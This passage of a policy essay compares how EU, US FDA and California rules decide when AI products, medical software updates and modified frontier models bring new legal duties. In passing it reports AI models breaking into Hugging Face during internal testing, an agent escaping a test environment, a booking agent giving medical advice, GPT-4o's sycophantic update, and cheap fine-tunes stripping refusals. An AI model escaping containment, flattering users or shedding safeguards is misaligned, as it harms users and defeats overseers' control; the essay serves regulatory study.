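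A legislature could avoid arguments about intent by basing the law on how people actually use a system, but it would have to choose a threshold. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 2 percent of them ask it for a diagnosis each month. A law that applies when 10 percent of users do this would exempt the chatbot, even though 2 million people a month ask it for one. A law that applies when 100,000 users do would cover it, and probably most other popular chatbots too. Under both laws, the duties would begin only after people had started relying on the product.

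Accounting for foreseeable misuse avoids that delay. The EU AI Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of this misuse as well as those of proper use. For the stroke app, foreseeable misuse would include doctors treating a missing alert as an all-clear.

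However, this rule only adds duties for systems that already count as high-risk. A legislature could put foreseeability into the definition of high-risk, covering any system that people will predictably use for a listed purpose. This might work well for a narrow product, but almost every listed purpose is foreseeable for a general-purpose chatbot, so the law would cover nearly all such chatbots regardless of how they are used.

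The AI Act deals with general-purpose systems mainly by moving responsibility to whoever gives them a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. This applies even if the company only writes instructions for somebody else's chatbot and does no training.

| What happens | Who becomes the provider of a high-risk system? |
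|---|---|
| A recruitment agency sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants | The agency |
| A hospital sets one up to decide which emergency patients to see first | The hospital |
| A job applicant uses one to improve a CV | Nobody |
| A person at home asks one whether chest pain is serious | Probably nobody |

The rule puts the duties on the party that chose the use. This is sensible for a hospital with its own technical staff, but a ten-person recruitment agency is less able to document and test a system it didn't build. The original provider must give the new provider information and technical access unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore end that duty, although separate rules still require makers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build on them. The text also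 doesn't specify how much use changes a system's purpose, so it's unclear whether one manager who pastes in a few CVs has changed it.

### When nobody chose the harmful use

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so it doesn't cover the person with chest pain. Agents create a different gap, because an agent may do something harmful that nobody chose to use it for.

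Suppose a clinic has an agent that books appointments. A patient writes that her chest hurts, and the agent tells her to take an aspirin and come in on Thursday. US device law excludes administrative functions such as booking, but it treats advising a patient as a device function. Neither the clinic nor the developer intended the agent to give medical advice, and the clinic has not changed the agent's purpose under Article 25. The FDA's new framework has a level for autonomous action, but this agent moved from one level to another during a single conversation. To classify it safely, a regulator would have to assess its capabilities.

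In that example, the law can at least hold a clinic responsible. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so they had no customer and no product label. A use-based law could treat the developer as the user and list certain internal activities, such as running agents with access to the open internet. That would cover agents that a company deliberately connects, but not one that escaped an isolated test environment, unless the law also covered the test itself. The legislature would then have to specify which models need precautions during testing, and it could not determine that from the test's intended purpose.

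### What other laws can do

Defenders of use-based rules can reply that other laws cover much of what a list of regulated uses leaves out. Someone who plans a poisoning with a chatbot's help commits a crime whatever the chatbot is for. A company whose chatbot pretends to be a licensed therapist may be breaking laws on consumer deception or professional licensing. Illinois, one of the states mentioned in Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025), restricted AI therapy that year.

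Liability law can also consider uses beyond a product's declared purpose. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective, so a disclaimer will not necessarily protect a chatbot company from liability to a patient harmed by following the chatbot's advice. A broad test of foreseeable use causes fewer problems in liability law than in a definition of regulated systems, because a court considers one injury and does not have to classify every chatbot in advance.

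Speakers at the FDA's 2025 meeting agreed less about who should be liable. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that liability usually falls on those who deploy a tool, because technology companies have no equivalent of medical malpractice arrangements. Provider groups have since lobbied the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned that premarket review can weaken liability, since a company may use FDA authorisation as a defence when a patient sues. Adding products to the regulated class may therefore not always protect people better.

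Relying on existing law works least well for the harms that frontier laws address. Criminal law usually requires a person with a guilty intention, and there may be no such person when an agent breaks into a computer system against its developer's wishes. The EU directive compensates individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it to recover its losses. Ordinary negligence law might help, but a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to test their models beforehand, but it does not give a regulator the results before release. A law that requires those results before release has to select which models it covers while their eventual uses are still unknown.

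## How medical device regulators handle software that changes after approval

A regulator can only classify a product as it exists at the time, but software companies keep changing their products afterwards. If the regulator ignores these changes, a company can win approval for one version and sell a quite different one. Reviewing every change, however, would make patients wait months for simple fixes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that AI devices cleared by the usual route in 2024 took a median of 151 days from submission to clearance.

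That route is the 510(k) process, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. Almarie and colleagues studied 168 AI devices, and 159 of them went through this process.

### The significant-change test

After clearance, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a new submission for two kinds of change, and the FDA quoted the same wording in 2024:

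- a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in its design or manufacturing process
- a major change in its intended use

A company that makes its algorithm much more accurate usually has to file, even though the change is an improvement. A stricter rule for devices in the highest risk class covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies.

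The manufacturer applies the test first. If it decides that a change needs no submission, it records the change in its own files, and the FDA may not see the reasoning unless it inspects the company. In 2017, the FDA published guidance that turns the test into a series of questions about software. Applied to the stroke app, they give roughly these answers:

| Change to the app | New submission? |
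|---|---|
| A security patch that affects nothing else | No |
| A bug fix that only returns the app to the specification the FDA cleared | No |
| A new way of sending alerts that could lose some of them, with no safeguard against this | Yes |
| Retraining that greatly increases the share of blockages the app detects | Yes |

Manufacturers are supposed to compare the new version of their software with the one the FDA last cleared, not with the most recent update. Otherwise, a company could make a large change in small steps without ever filing. But the FDA gives no percentage at which a change in accuracy becomes significant, so two careful companies could treat the same update differently.

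### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The significant-change test suits a locked algorithm, which gives the same output for the same input until its manufacturer replaces it. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour as it processes new data. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* argues that rules written for slowly updated devices cause minor problems for models that companies retrain occasionally, and major ones for models that learn in real time or nearly so. If an algorithm updated itself every night, its manufacturer would have to decide 365 times a year whether the change was significant. At 151 days per review, the FDA would finish assessing a version months after a newer one had replaced it.

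The AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2019 were typically locked. In a discussion paper that year, the agency proposed reviewing future changes as part of the original application. The company would specify what might change and how it would make and test each change. Congress wrote this idea into law in 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

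### Predetermined change control plans

Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised. The agency explains what such a predetermined change control plan should contain in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it finalised that December. It issued the current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, lists the same three parts in the newer version:

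1. **Description of modifications.** The company lists each planned change and the performance it expects afterwards. It also states how often it will update the device, whether the software will make the change automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test.
2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the algorithm, test the result and release the update. It sets the passing score in advance.
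3. **Impact assessment.** The company compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes might affect one another and what they add up to.

The FDA authorises the plan together with the device. If the FDA cannot resolve a problem with the plan, the company can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

A plan cannot take a device outside its intended use. The FDA also expects to refuse most changes to the "indications for use", which describe the patients and conditions a device is for, because it would struggle to judge their safety in advance. The guidance gives hypothetical examples:

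| Device | Change its plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software to patients |
| Intensive care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
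| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, or compatibility with more X-ray machines | Also flagging collapsed lungs |

Of these examples, the intensive care monitor most resembles a frontier model that gains an unexpected ability. The company retrains its algorithm to detect more cases, then discovers that the algorithm can also predict them. In the FDA's example, the company wants to advertise this ability, so it has to file. The FDA doesn't discuss a company that notices a new ability and makes no claim about it.

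A company may skip a planned change or file a normal submission for it. But it will probably need a new submission before making a significant change that the plan does not cover, or making a planned change by a different method. Selling the altered device without that submission would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, which allows the government to seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

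The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators agreed on principles for these plans in 2023. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the American plans as the most developed reference point for the AI Act's exception for pre-planned changes.

### Adding a new X-ray machine

Suppose a company sells the feeding tube software, which moves X-rays with a suspected misplaced tube to the front of the radiologist's queue. The original version finds 90 percent of misplaced tubes, and its plan allows the company to extend the software to new models of X-ray machine. The numbers are invented, but the procedure follows the FDA's guidance.

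The company retrains the algorithm on images from the new machine. It then tests the retrained algorithm on 400 X-rays that show misplaced tubes, from hospitals that supplied no training images. Three radiologists have agreed on the correct answer for each X-ray, and the developers cannot access the test set. The plan sets the acceptance limit at 85 percent, and the whole 95 percent confidence interval must be above it.

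| Misplaced tubes found | Sensitivity | 95 percent confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87.1% to 92.9% | Pass |
| 352 of 400 | 88% | 84.8% to 91.2% | Fail |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 84.1% to 95.9% | Fail |

In the last row, the algorithm does as well as in the first, but 100 X-rays are too few to rule out a sensitivity below 85 percent. The company would also need a limit for false alarms, since an algorithm that flagged every X-ray would find every misplaced tube.

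If the update passes, the company changes the label, tells its customers and releases the new version without asking the FDA. If it fails, the company records the failure and investigates. If the cause has nothing to do with the plan, such as damaged files from a hospital, the company may test again. If the algorithm is worse on the new machine and the company can't fix it, the company can't release the update under the plan. Lowering the limit to 80 percent would mean changing the plan. Replacing the three radiologists with one would depart from the protocol, and the FDA says a company that has to switch to a different standard for the correct answers needs a new submission.

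*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) points out that only an "unresolvable failure" rules out a change, so a company can fix a problem and retest. Retesting is reasonable, but each retest is another chance for an inadequate version to pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 10 percent chance of passing, and the company tests five independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it, but does not limit the number of attempts.

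The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose the company compared each version only with the previous one and accepted a drop in sensitivity of up to 5 percentage points each time. After three updates, sensitivity could fall from 90 to 75 percent even though every version passed its test. Comparing each version with the original under the same limit would keep sensitivity from falling below 85 percent.

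The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring, retrained its locked algorithm under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data the company had not used for training. The company also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

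### Few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 they found (5.4 percent) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The public documents for 72 percent of the plans included all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users.

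Almarie and colleagues found a higher rate in 2024, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent) had plans. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because if both were right, there would have been only 15 plans in 2023 and 2025 combined. The researchers may have used different lists of devices or different definitions of a plan, but in both studies the great majority of devices had none.

Dabek and colleagues could not identify what is keeping companies from using plans. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to the work a plan requires before the company knows whether it will save time, and suggests that the FDA's emphasis on individual consultations may discourage some companies. A manufacturer that expects one major update every few years may find it easier to file a normal submission. Other companies may be making only changes that don't need a submission, so they would have no use for a plan.

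These studies do not establish whether any authorised device keeps learning while hospitals use it, because they count plans without separating automatic updates from manual ones. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates but advises companies to limit how far the software can change itself. Fibresolve's update was an ordinary retraining of a locked algorithm. The review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not generally permit a device to learn by itself, or its maker to replace the model without restriction.

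### How small differences add up across devices

A device can also change over several generations of products. Company B gets clearance because its device resembles company A's, and company C because its device resembles B's. Each step may be small, but the last device can be very different from the first. Critics call this predicate creep.

*Left to Their Own Devices*, a 2010 article, traces one such chain. In 1995 the FDA cleared a system that tested for illicit drugs. In 2005 it cleared software that helped to diagnose autoimmune disorders, with the drug-testing system as the predicate. In 2008 it cleared a test that identifies where in the body a tumour began, with the autoimmune software as the predicate. All three used a computer program that compared a patient's sample with a database.

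AI devices show the same pattern. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the predicates of 98 devices that help radiologists read images. All 25 devices meant to support a diagnosis descended from two products, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures. The fracture software was the predicate for Transpara, software for detecting breast cancer, which became the most common predicate for later breast cancer software. Among the descendants of the breast lesion product, breast ultrasound software was the predicate for a program that detects coronary artery disease.

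Youssef and colleagues accept that these clearances may satisfy the FDA's definition of substantial equivalence, but they object that finding a fracture and finding a tumour are different diagnostic tasks. When the organ changes, the predicate's safety record is weak evidence of how the new device will perform. The change does not prove that the device is unsafe, since companies may also submit test results for the new use.

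Whether a chain has drifted also depends on how broadly one describes the devices. All 67 triage devices in the study descend from the stroke app, Viz.AI Contact. Fewer than half of them analyze brain images, but the researchers found no mismatch among them, presumably because all of them sort images by urgency.

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) studied clearances from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third of the AI devices descended from products without AI. In Almarie's 2024 sample, the median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain of predicates could pass through four or five generations in a decade.

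Section 515C prevents change control plans from speeding this up. If a predicate has a plan, a new device must match the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one updated under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a further submission. Without this rule, a competitor could claim equivalence to a version the FDA had never examined.

### What recalls can show

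If updates often made devices dangerous, recalls might show it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recall events. About 43 percent of these events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices.

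The researchers sorted the causes into five categories, including changes made after clearance. The other four categories account for 180 of the 182 events, 109 of which were errors in diagnosis or measurement, so at most two were attributed to later changes. This suggests that the first review misses more problems than later updates create. But the manufacturers supplied the causes, and the study excluded software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so a bad update that a company quietly replaced would not be counted.

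Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report less certain results in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent for those with one. After adjusting for other characteristics, they estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the risk of recall at any given time, but the confidence interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

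Hardware made a clearer difference. Companies had recalled 12.1 percent of products combining software with a physical device, compared with 2.1 percent of software-only products. Among the recalled devices, the most frequently reported problem was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected. Muehlematter and colleagues likewise thought only a few recalls might have involved the AI component. Recall rates are therefore a poor measure of how often an algorithm goes wrong.

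### Monitoring after approval

A change control plan leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer, which runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. The manufacturer should summarise its updates when it next files a submission, but the FDA doesn't intend to reassess whether they were adequate. The agency therefore depends on good monitoring to discover that a plan was too lax.

Monitoring matters for locked algorithms too, because they may become less accurate if a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating older patients. The significant-change test does not catch this problem, known as data drift, because the manufacturer has not changed the device.

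Critics think the FDA collects too little evidence before and after authorisation. Only 3 of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested on whether they improved patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Lee and colleagues found that 59 percent of the recalls they studied were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 open for more than three years. They suggest making clearances expire unless the company produces confirming data, which would force a second review even if the company had made no changes.

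The FDA asks manufacturers to monitor their devices after software updates. In its guidance on change control plans, it recommends that companies describe how they will track safety and performance after each update, and whether they can return to an earlier version. Under section 515C, the agency can also require a company to give notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan. Baumhardt sees a move towards more formal monitoring, because the final guidance recommends surveillance plans and procedures, while the draft mentioned only real-world monitoring. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft guidance, issued by the FDA in 2025, that also covers plans for detecting data drift. But these guidance documents are only recommendations, and the 2025 one carries less weight because it is a draft.

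In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a Paragon Health Institute paper, Coleman (2025) argues for limiting extra monitoring to AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. The general safety rules would cover the rest. This would save effort on products such as a locked program that measures bones on an X-ray, but the FDA would have to decide which devices are unpredictable enough and revisit that decision as manufacturers update them.

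## When does an updated frontier model count as a new one?

Medical device regulators can compare an updated product with the version they cleared. Regulators usually haven't cleared any version of a frontier model, so legislators have had to find other ways to decide when an update brings new duties. The EU's rules depend mainly on who made the change and how much compute they used, while California lets large developers write their own criteria.

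### Updates by the original developer

The European Commission treats a general-purpose model as one model from the start of its large pre-training run. Any later training by the original developer, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's life cycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distil, compress and merge models so often that it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), fine-tuning by the original developer never creates a new model.

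This spares developers new paperwork for every fine-tuned version, but it also prevents them from escaping existing duties by renaming an update. They must keep the model's documentation current and, if the model is in the strictest tier, keep assessing its risks.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies that deadline to the model's entire life cycle. A developer could apparently release a model in July 2025, put it through another year of reinforcement learning and keep the 2027 deadline, even though a weaker model released a month later had no grace period.

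### The one-third rule for everyone else

Different rules apply to a downstream modifier, a company that alters somebody else's model. The European Commission considers the modifier a provider, with legal duties of its own, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's FAQ describes such cases as exceptional.

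For the model with 100 billion active parameters from the first section, pre-training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer released it at that point, the threshold for modifiers would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP. To exceed it, a modifier would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion additional tokens, a third of the original dataset. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on each token takes more compute in a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, the same amount of new data could exceed the limit for a large model but not for a small one.

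Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute use a third of a legal threshold instead: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. The table applies both versions to the example.

| Modification by another company | Compute in FLOP | Share of original | Provider if original compute is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
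|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 15 million tokens to remove refusals | 9 × 10^18 | 0.0001% | No | No |
| Training on 50 billion tokens of medical text | 3 × 10^22 | 0.3% | No | No |
| A large reinforcement learning run | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | No | Yes |
| Training on 6 trillion more tokens | 3.6 × 10^24 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

In this example, the fallback threshold is 90 times lower than the real one, so a developer that keeps its compute secret can create duties for the companies that build on its model.

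The reinforcement learning run shows a gap in the rules, because its legal consequences depend on who does the training. When a company builds on existing weights, the Commission includes the compute that went into them, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25. If the original developer had done this training, it would have had to notify the Commission of a model presumed to have systemic risk. Another company doing the same training would not count as a provider under the rough test, because it would use only 22 percent of the original compute, which is less than one-third. The Commission could still argue that the change in the model was significant, since the one-third figure is only an indication.

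A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties of the strictest tier.

### A six-dollar change

The first row of the table is the most worrying because even a small fine-tune can remove a model's safeguards. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, 9 × 10^18 FLOP costs about $6, and the modifier could use about 330,000 times as much compute before reaching the threshold. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then followed nearly any harmful instruction.

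The Commission's reasoning partly justifies this approach. It makes those who modify a model extensively responsible because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such extensive training will change the model's risks. It is easy to foresee that someone could remove safeguards with little compute, so the developer of a model with systemic risk should consider this before releasing the weights. But the model in the example was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so neither its developer nor the modifier has to assess that risk unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

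Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so OpenAI still held the weights. The Commission decides case by case who has modified a model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A model that a customer fine-tunes on the developer's servers might therefore count as part of the original model's life cycle, making the developer responsible for it. That would be reasonable, since the developer can inspect the training data and refuse the job.

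### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could measure how differently the modified model behaves rather than how much compute the modification took. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, sets out two ways to do this.

Their preferred method scores both models on four broad abilities and adds up the differences:

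d = Σ |original scoreᵢ − modified scoreᵢ|

Suppose three updates each raise a different score by one point. The total distance from the original is three points, although no score has changed by more than one. Adding up the differences catches gradual change across several abilities that a limit on the change in any one score would miss. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers.

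The other method compares the two models' answers to individual questions, adjusting for how often they would agree by chance. It is better at detecting narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions are used.

For frontier laws, narrow changes may matter most. A model that has become much better at one step in making a pathogen might score almost the same on four broad abilities, and one that has lost its refusals might score exactly the same because it has gained no ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities (what a model tends to do) but leave this for later work. Comparing answers to a set of harmful requests could probably detect lost refusals, although the method was designed for multiple-choice tests and its extension to other formats is untested.

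They also point out that it is much harder to add skills or knowledge to a model than to remove them. The same amount of compute can therefore have very different effects, depending on the purpose of the training. This is a serious problem for the one-third rule, which treats a thousand GPU-hours of training on poetry the same as a thousand spent removing safeguards.

### Updating the safety report

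Treating an updated model as the same model would be risky if its developer could rely on an old safety assessment. The EU's Code of Practice addresses this risk. It is voluntary, but it gives developers of models with systemic risk a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. Under the version reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the Code must explain in a report to the AI Office why it considers each model's risks acceptable, and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

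The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives these examples:

- one of the listed conditions has occurred
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, for example through post-training or more inference compute
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways
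- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss
- new evidence or better testing methods suggest that the assessment was materially wrong

If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". It normally gives the AI Office the new report within five business days of confirming the update.

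Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, even if none of these events has occurred. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

These triggers cover most of what the compute tests miss. For example, giving a model a debugger like the one in Big Sleep adds no training compute but could require a new report. However, the developer is the first to interpret the word "materially", which weakens the triggers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company could make its internal checks more definite by running quick tests after every doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods), after each phase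 of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or using it for important internal work. A change in the results would then lead to a full assessment. METR published this as an example, not as its own recommendation.

CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026. Many disputes over what counts as material may therefore never become public.

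### High-risk systems and planned changes

For systems with a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, the AI Act has a test closer to the one in device law. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment, and a customer who made the change becomes its provider.

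CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department starts using the system to decide promotions as well, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether it would be one if the department only retrained the system on the past year's applications or lowered the score needed for the shortlist.

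The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version. That version could still count as the same model for its developer under the Commission's life-cycle rule, even though the switch could make the vendor's ranking system a new one in law.

Article 43(4) is the nearest AI equivalent to the change control plans that the FDA authorises for devices. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The definition in Article 3(23) also excludes other changes that the provider planned. A provider therefore has a reason to make its first assessment broad, since each change it covers may not need another assessment later.

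The big difference is that the FDA reviews a device company's plan, while providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products in the EU would judge their own. Nobody has practical experience with the EU plans yet, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules to allow time for standards and other support, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains.

Even a good plan can miss effects outside the product. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' surgical risk. A second program uses the score when suggesting anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the threshold for alarms after surgery. The provider of the first program recalibrates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two were designed for the old scores, so their performance may get worse even though nobody has changed them.

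CERRE recommends keeping routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification. That would suit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper. But CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, a safeguard that would burden such companies. The FDA's practice of comparing a device with the last cleared version serves the same purpose.

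None of this is easy to apply to general-purpose systems, because they have no initial conformity assessment and therefore no approved purpose or set of planned changes to compare an update with.

### California's undefined term

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified" or give an example, though the federal FRONTIER Act bill does give one. Instead, a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a report.

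Letting companies define the term has some advantages, because a developer knows its own training process and a detailed definition in the statute might soon be outdated. But if their definitions differ, two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. A large developer can also revise its criterion, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must report substantial changes too, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to tell anyone how they identify those changes.

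SB 53 also requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to others. A developer can substantially modify a model and use it throughout the company without publishing anything about the update. Large developers must consider risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, but their summaries of internal risks are normally due only every three months, so the state might not learn about a dangerous update until three months later.

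The European Commission considers a general-purpose model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or that affects people's rights. CERRE points out that "essential" is unclear, because a model first used for back-office work may gradually become necessary for serving customers.

### Three releases that test the rules

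On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. It said afterwards that the results of its usual tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

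No compute threshold would have identified this update as important, and under the EU's life-cycle rule it was still the same model. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published that July, comes closer to covering it, because a material change in a model's tendencies can require a new report before release. But OpenAI would first have had to notice the change and decide that flattery affected one of the large-scale risks in its report, such as harmful manipulation.

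Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. At the time, OpenAI was free to define the term itself. Today, SB 53 would require a report only if the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. In the EU, whether GPT-4.1 counted as a new model would depend on whether it came from a new pre-training run, not on its new name. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

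The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came in February 2026 and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity, though the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

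A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required at that level. These were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

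The dispute was over what the framework required once OpenAI decided that the model had High capability. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had to publish a report, because it had published one. OpenAI had used the model's safety report to clarify when the safeguards were required, so the clarification appeared with the release it affected. A device company could not do this under a change control plan, because it has to set its passing score before testing the update.

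### Could a frontier model have a change plan?

The Code of Practice already contains the beginnings of such a plan. A safety report must outline how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards the developer will add. But the developer doesn't have to keep to this forecast. To turn it into a plan, the developer would have to commit to specific changes and tests, and someone else would have to approve them.

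A plan could cover some changes more easily than others. One plausible division is:

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on new chips | Yes | Identical outputs |
| Storing the parameters less precisely to save memory | Yes | Safeguards still work and test results stay within limits |
| Post-training on specified data, up to a compute limit | Probably | Dangerous abilities stay below a limit and refusals are no weaker |
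| Adding a tool from an agreed list | Probably | The same, with the tool available during tests |
| A much larger reinforcement learning run | No | A full new assessment |
| Releasing the weights | No | A full new assessment |

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this could work by prediction alone. They know of no way to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and do not expect one soon. A plan would therefore have to rely on testing each update after training and before release, as device plans do.

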